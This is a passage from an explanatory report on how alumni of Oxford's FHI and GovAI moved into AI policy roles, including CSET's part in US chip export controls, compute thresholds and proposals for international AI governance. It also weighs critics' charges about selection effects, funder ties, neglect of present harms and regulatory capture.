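| Jason Matheny | Worked at Oxford before IARPA, probably as an FHI affiliate | Founding director | White House, then head of the research institute RAND |
| Helen Toner | GovAI research affiliate, 2018 | Director of strategy | CSET's executive director |
| Carrick Flynn | GovAI's founding assistant director | Research fellow | Ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost |
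| Roxanne Heston | Assisted GovAI's research; in the Oxford team in 2017 | Research analyst | State Department, then METR's policy staff |
| Remco Zwetsloot | GovAI research affiliate | Research fellow | Co-founded the Horizon Institute, which places technology specialists in federal offices |

Flynn had the closest tie to FHI. Bostrom, quoted by Sandberg, recalled him arriving with a Yale law degree and volunteering for the lowliest office tasks. Matheny's tie is the hardest to confirm. The Cipher Brief's *Jason Matheny* says only that he worked at Oxford University, and the claim that he was an FHI research affiliate comes from Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site. Most of CSET's founders had no background at FHI or GovAI. Open Philanthropy named seven founders besides Matheny, including a former CIA analyst and a former appeals court judge, and only Toner had come through GovAI.

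CSET's best-known work is on computer chips. Making the most advanced chips requires highly specialised machines, mostly supplied by a few companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. In 2020 Saif Khan, Flynn and others at CSET proposed that the three countries and their allies jointly restrict sales of these machines to China.

By 2021 Matheny, Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra of CSET had all joined the Biden administration, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). Matheny held three White House posts at once, including coordinator for technology at the National Security Council, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech National Security and China* (2024).

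On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of high-performance AI chips and the machines for making them, and said it would normally refuse licences. It also relied on the foreign direct product rule, which the United States uses to claim control over goods made abroad with American technology. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to impose similar controls. Nvidia designed weaker chips that stayed within the American limits, and the department banned those too later in 2023.

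Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told The Wire China that CSET was one of the two most influential bodies outside government in shaping the chip controls. The other was a congressional commission on AI, on which Matheny also sat. But the first Trump administration had already used the foreign direct product rule against China's Huawei, and several former officials called Chhabra a key architect of the 2022 policy. Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan do not appear to have held posts at FHI or GovAI. Oxford's contribution to the controls is therefore limited to Matheny, whose tie to Oxford is poorly documented, and Flynn's research.

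The controls clearly affected trade. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 per cent in 2022 to 13 per cent in 2024, although the company's sales there almost tripled. The controls' effect on China's progress in AI is much harder to measure. Gina Raimondo, who enforced the controls as Commerce Secretary, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". In August 2025 the second Trump administration lifted a ban on one of Nvidia's weaker chips, the H20, in exchange for 15 per cent of the proceeds.

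The policy is also in tension with Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding CSET. Open Philanthropy had argued that American security officials cared too much about technological superiority, and that pursuing it single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races more likely. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Supporters of the controls can answer that a lead gives American developers time to be careful, but this helps only if developers use the time that way.

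The funder had also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left in 2021, and that August the funder recommended another $38.9 million. CSET put its total funding at more than $100 million.

Toner, whose time on OpenAI's board overlapped with her work at CSET, became CSET's interim executive director on 2 September 2025, according to its *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*. She was still interim director when she testified to a Senate committee in April 2026. The word "interim" no longer appears in her title in CSET's *Helen Toner*, but it still does on GovAI's website. In a 2026 Fortune article, summarised in CSET's *AI Governance*, she argued that testing models before release is not enough because companies also use advanced systems internally. Her example was an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

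### Heim and computing power

Lennart Heim worked at GovAI on the more general question of why governments should regulate AI through hardware, as the chip controls do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which he wrote with Anderljung, Brundage and others, argues that chips are easier to control than data or algorithms. Large data centres are hard to hide. A government can deny someone a chip, but it can't recall an algorithm once people have copied it. Chips can also be counted, and few companies can make the best ones.

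Regulators can also estimate how much computing went into a model:

operations = number of chips × speed of each × share of that speed in use × time

If a company trains a general-purpose model for 100 days on 10,000 chips, each running at 40 per cent of its peak 10¹⁵ operations a second, the training takes about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that such models pose systemic risk above 10²⁵, so this one would face extra duties. The count is only a rough guide to danger, because better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same computing. Heim has argued for using such thresholds as a first filter to identify models that need closer testing.

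Heim went on to RAND. GovAI's web page still lists him as a researcher there and a professor at RAND's graduate school, but the same page is out of date on Leung and Toner.

### Trager and O'Keefe on new rules

Robert Trager was already an established political scientist in California when he joined GovAI, where he leads work on international governance. He also co-directs the university's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), which he co-wrote, proposes an international body that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each country's regulator enforced agreed minimum standards. Member states would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

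Civil aviation has a similar system, in which a UN agency audits national regulators. The scheme is attractive because governments keep control of their own companies and still have a reason to join. But the trade penalties would have little effect unless the largest AI powers took part, and the scheme does not cover military AI.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer, was a research affiliate at Oxford when he led *The Windfall Clause* (2020), an FHI report whose co-authors included Dafoe, Garfinkel, Leung and Flynn. Under the clause, an AI company promises, before it knows whether it will become enormously rich, to give away a share of any yearly profits above a very high threshold for the general good. The threshold might be 1 per cent of the world's economic output, which is now roughly a trillion dollars, so the promise costs almost nothing to make today. This is the clause's main attraction, but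 it is unclear who could enforce it against a company that rich. No leading developer is known to have adopted it.

After leaving OpenAI, O'Keefe became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank. A perfectly obedient AI agent would commit crimes if its user asked. *Law-Following AI* (2025), which he wrote with three colleagues, argues that developers should design agents to refuse illegal orders, and that this matters most in government, where an official planning an abuse of power now needs help from people who might refuse. The law would place duties on AI agents without granting them rights. The hard part is deciding what an agent should do when the law is unclear or unjust.

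### Ó hÉigeartaigh, Ord and advice to governments

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh continued working on FHI's subject at Cambridge. While still an administrator at Oxford, he helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which three others had founded in 2012, and became its first executive director. Sandberg calls him "instrumental in making it real". He now directs an AI programme at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and sits on GovAI's board.

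Toby Ord stayed at FHI and reached governments mainly through his book *The Precipice* (2020), which put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one caused by unaligned AI at one in ten. Both figures are Ord's judgements, not the output of a model. He advised the UN Secretary-General's office and contributed to the UN's 2020 *Human Development Report*, and Boris Johnson quoted the book to the UN General Assembly as Prime Minister. In 2021 Ord, Leung, Anderljung and others wrote *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which a minister praised in a speech. This shows that officials were listening, but not that the work changed policy.

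Ord's recent essays are about how AI improves. In one from 2025, he suggests that AI agents may have a "half-life": if an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person *T* hours, its chance of success on a task of *t* hours is about 2^(−*t*/*T*). An agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would then be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of less than a minute. The pattern roughly fitted METR's results for models up to early 2025, but later models might not follow it.

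In another 2025 essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord observed that companies were getting more of their improvements by letting models compute for longer while answering, and fewer by training larger models. This matters for Heim's thresholds because a rule that counts only training compute would miss part of what makes a system capable. A company could also run an expensive, very capable version for its own staff long before selling one to the public.

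## Did the institutes produce these leaders, and what do critics say?

FHI and GovAI offered people an early start in a tiny field, time for research, contact with funders, colleagues who would later be hiring, and eventually training programmes. Any of these could help a career, but it is hard to show how much they did because both institutes picked people who were likely to succeed anyway.

### What the institutes offered

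The early start probably mattered most. A photograph in Sandberg's history, from the 2017 launch of Dafoe's programme, shows nine people, including GovAI's next director, a future adviser to a British prime minister, a future senior director at Google DeepMind and two of CSET's early staff. When companies and governments began hiring for AI policy a few years later, hardly anyone else had comparable experience. But these people had chosen an obscure subject before employers were looking for expertise in it, and the same judgement might have served them well elsewhere.

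FHI's researchers had no teaching duties and, as Ough notes, faced less and less pressure to publish in the usual academic ways. This freedom came as funding grew. Between November 2005 and July 2007, when money was short, the institute produced 40 journal papers, partly to satisfy its grants. Later, researchers had protected time for projects that few departments would have commissioned, such as Bostrom's five years on *Superintelligence*. This freedom explains less about someone like Leung, who rose by building and running teams.

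Open Philanthropy funded several of the places where alumni worked, including FHI and CSET, and it employed Toner before she joined CSET. From 2021, FHI shared a building with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar nonprofits. Someone trusted at one grantee could easily become known at another. This evidence is circumstantial, since it does not show that the funder recommended anyone for a job.

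GovAI's training programmes are partly meant to place people in jobs. The advertisement for GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* offers independent research with a mentor and lists Anthropic, OpenAI, CSET and RAND among the places where alumni have gone. GovAI has also lent visiting scholars to Britain's science and technology department and to the OECD, an intergovernmental body. These secondments are the clearest case of an institute helping people into policy work, because they immediately put a researcher inside a government office. GovAI now also pays people for a year to start new organisations.

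### The 26 authors of the malicious-use report

A workshop in Oxford in February 2017 gives some idea of how useful the contacts were. Brundage, then at FHI, and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk brought together experts on AI, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism to discuss how people might misuse AI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the results a year later. It had 26 authors from 14 institutions (Cussins, 2018, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*).

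The report covered only technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. One of its examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to steal a password. Messages tailored to each person work better than a mass mailing, which fools few of the many people it reaches, but tailoring them takes research. AI can do that work for thousands of targets at once.

Several of the report's suggestions reappear in later work by its authors and their colleagues. It raised the idea of controlling access to models centrally, which Shevlane developed as structured access. It also called for security features in AI chips and for deliberate attacks on AI systems to find their weaknesses, which are now part of AISI's job. In 2019 OpenAI, where Brundage and Jack Clark worked, at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

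More than half of the authors went on to notable posts in AI companies, AI research or policy:

| Author | Affiliation in 2018 | Later post | Tie to FHI or GovAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | FHI | OpenAI, then AVERI | FHI employee |
| Allan Dafoe | FHI and Yale | Google DeepMind | GovAI's founder |
| Ben Garfinkel | FHI | GovAI's executive director | Both |
| Owain Evans | FHI | Truthful AI | FHI employee |
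| Carrick Flynn | FHI | CSET | Both |
| Sebastian Farquhar | FHI | Google DeepMind | FHI affiliation |
| Clare Lyle | FHI | Google DeepMind | FHI affiliation |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI's board, CSET | GovAI research affiliate |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Cambridge | Cambridge AI programme | Former FHI administrator |
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Anthropic's chief executive | None known |
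| Jack Clark | OpenAI | Co-founder of Anthropic | None known |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | Co-founder of Transluce | None known |
| Gregory Allen | Center for a New American Security | Pentagon, then a Washington think tank | None known |
| Paul Scharre | Center for a New American Security | Senior post at the same think tank | None known |

At least nine of the 26 authors had a tie to FHI or GovAI, and seven of those gave FHI as an affiliation in the report. The proportion is weak evidence about the field as a whole, because FHI co-organised the workshop and drew on its own staff. Some of the ties also came late. Dafoe was already at Yale when he joined FHI, and Toner was already at Open Philanthropy when she became an affiliate. Amodei and Clark, the two authors with the most power over AI today, reached their positions without a post at either institute.

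They did need to meet people, and the workshop helped. Participants included Amodei, Clark, Jan Leike and Amanda Askell, who all later worked at Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. They had other ways of knowing one another, so the workshop was at most one link among several.

The table is also relevant to Allen's high opinion of CSET's influence over the chip controls. He had written this report with Toner and Flynn, who both joined CSET's early staff, so he is not impartial, though he may well be right.

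### Why a list of successes proves little

Lists like this one leave out people who spent time at an institute and did not become leaders. They also cannot show who would have become a leader without it.

To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose an institute receives 1,000 applications and admits the 100 people it thinks best. Ten years later, 30 of the 100 hold senior posts, compared with 45 of the 900 it rejected. The success rates are 30 per cent and 5 per cent, so the institute seems to have made people six times as likely to succeed.

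If 24 of the 30 would have reached senior posts anyway, the institute added six leaders, or 6 percentage points. The other 19 points of the gap come from its skill at choosing strong candidates. A list of the 30 names on its website would not show how much of the gap the institute caused.

Both institutes were very selective. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and took 81 fellows, more than 220 applications for each place. At FHI, Sandberg says, university rules made it nearly impossible to hire people without a conventional academic background, such as a research post at an elite university. FHI's short contracts then filtered the staff again. The people who got in and stayed already had good prospects before the institutes taught them anything.

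A fairer test would compare applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed. The two groups should be similar, so a lasting difference in their careers would probably come from the programme. GovAI has built its first full database of what its alumni did next, but it would also need to track the applicants who only just missed. FHI's hiring freeze allows another test, because it shut out candidates in 2020 for reasons unrelated to their ability. Their later careers would suggest what they lost by not getting a place at FHI.

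### What the placement figures say

GovAI says that its programmes have hundreds of alumni, and that they have held roles at places including the US Senate, the Department of War, the EU's AI Office and the three leading AI companies. It does not say how many alumni went to each, and "held roles" could cover anything from an internship to a directorship.

According to the annual report, about 60 per cent of fellows were in longer-term AI governance jobs a year after their fellowship. Most of the others were in graduate study, temporary work or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. That is a good result for a three-month programme, but it doesn't show how many fellows were already heading for such jobs.

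LinkedIn profiles provide a rough outside check. Of 647 people whose profiles listed at least one of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance, 139, or 21.5 per cent, had done more than one. GovAI was close to the average, with 24 of its 118 fellows in the sample having done another fellowship. Fifteen had done one before GovAI and 12 afterwards, including a few who had done both. Thirteen people had moved directly between GovAI and ERA, a similar programme.

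Because of this overlap, several programmes can claim credit for the same career. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes a researcher who took its fellowship, later became a research scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. GovAI's annual report also lists a scholar who went to Microsoft in 2025, probably the same person. Adding up every fellowship's successes would therefore overstate how many people they helped.

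By a quick count, about 80 per cent of the people in the LinkedIn sample still worked in AI safety, and 4.5 per cent worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The 80 per cent figure is probably too high, because the sample covers perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention an old fellowship. The count also used no formal definition of working in AI safety, whereas GovAI's 60 per cent covers only settled jobs in governance.

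### One funder, one outlook?

Brendan Bordelon made the best-known case against the network in *How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington* (*Politico*, October 2023). He reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute, which paid for AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies while Congress considered new AI laws. Critics feared that these specialists would focus lawmakers on distant catastrophes and steer them towards rules that suited the leading companies. Remco Zwetsloot, the former GovAI affiliate who co-founded Horizon, replied that it did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk.

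GovAI's finances show how close funders and grantees can be. Its named institutional funders in 2025 were Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. GovAI lists Longview's AI programme director, Michael Aird, as an affiliate. Tallinn, who finances much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, both invested in Anthropic. None of this shows that a funder dictated a conclusion, but outsiders would find it almost impossible to detect subtler influence, such as a researcher avoiding a subject that donors dislike.

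GovAI's board overlaps with other institutions too. In late November 2026 it had four members:

- Helen Toner, who runs CSET, has been a GovAI affiliate and sat on OpenAI's board.
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, sat on OpenAI's board with her.
- Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh leads an AI programme at Cambridge and used to be an administrator at FHI.
- Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, wrote a report on China's AI capabilities for FHI in 2018.

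Toby Ord, another FHI veteran, was also a member in early 2026. So a small group oversees an organisation that trains people for the group's own institutions. Yet Toner and McCauley are hard to describe as friends of the industry, since they voted to dismiss Sam Altman as head of OpenAI.

The shared funder matters less because the people it paid often disagree on policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who interned at FHI, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would have to lead a crash project to build superintelligence ahead of China. Bostrom's open global investment model is an alternative to such a project, while Trager favours international certification.

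Ding takes a different view from CSET's chip specialists. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries gain power more by spreading a new technology through their whole economy than by inventing it first. If he is right, denying China the most advanced chips matters less than supporters of the controls assume.

The arguments go back to FHI. Eric Drexler, a senior researcher there, wrote in 2019 that much AI safety research wrongly pictured advanced AI as a single agent with goals of its own. He thought a collection of specialised services could do most of the useful work more safely. Garfinkel spent much of a 2020 interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast criticising the classic arguments for AI risk, including Bostrom's. Brundage and colleagues admitted to "many disagreements" among themselves.

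GovAI alumni have worked at both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the Tony Blair Institute, so the charge that they share a single outlook fails on policy. It holds better on AI risk, since most of the prominent alumni believe that AI could soon become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

### Extinction and present harms

Other critics object to that premise because it may crowd out other concerns. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had helped pay for the malicious-use report, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that the letter focused on imaginary risks. They wanted attention to existing harms, including worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power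 in a few companies. They blamed longtermism, a philosophy that owes much to FHI. Torres went further and, as Ough reports, took Bostrom's 1996 email as evidence that eugenics motivates longtermism.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this criticism in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, they showed some participants headlines about AI destroying humanity. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern.

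That answers the claim about public attention, but it doesn't settle how funders and researchers should divide their limited money and time, and there Gebru and her co-authors have a point. GovAI does study some present effects. One of its projects estimated that language models could directly affect 17 per cent of workers' tasks at an average American company, or 47 per cent if companies built the models into some of their software. The malicious-use report also covered surveillance and propaganda. But none of the eight research areas that GovAI lists on its website is devoted to discrimination, privacy or the treatment of the workers who label training data.

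### Moving between companies and their judges

Leung went from OpenAI to the government institute that tests OpenAI's models. In 2025, GovAI researchers gave companies feedback on their safety frameworks and also helped policymakers understand those frameworks. That November, the AI minister, Leung and a policy specialist from Anthropic spoke at an event in GovAI's London office.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, which happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself instead of the public. Seven of the experts described a cultural form, in which officials defer to companies because of their prestige. The researchers recommended independent funding, stricter ethics requirements and more technical expertise inside government. Kevin Wei, the lead author, is now a research scholar at GovAI,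 so the network makes room for this criticism.

The main defence of such moves is the shortage of expertise in government that Garfinkel describes. Many of the people who understand AI have worked at the companies, and a ministry that refused to hire them would have to believe what the companies told it. AISI's success in breaking models' safeguards gives this defence some support. But AISI needs the companies' goodwill, and outsiders cannot tell whether its staff soften findings to keep it.

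### Does safety regulation protect the biggest companies?

American investors and officials make almost the opposite complaint, that the network wants too much regulation. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen compares sincere safety advocates to the Baptists who supported Prohibition out of conviction. He compares company bosses who want rules that keep out competitors to the bootleggers who supported it because they would profit.

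David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025, after Clark published an essay about his fears of AI. Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" that was hurting start-ups. Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California safety law the company had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue.

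Sacks could have found better evidence in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), which Anderljung wrote with Leung, O'Keefe, Brundage and others. It suggested that governments might require a licence to develop or release the most capable models. Anderljung's co-authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, all of which could afford to apply for a licence. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed, however, mainly worried that companies would use their influence to get weak rules or none.

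Both kinds of capture are possible, and which is the greater danger depends on the details of the rule. AVERI estimates that a level 2 audit costs $1 million or more. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it could put a small competitor out of business if lawmakers set the exemption threshold too low.
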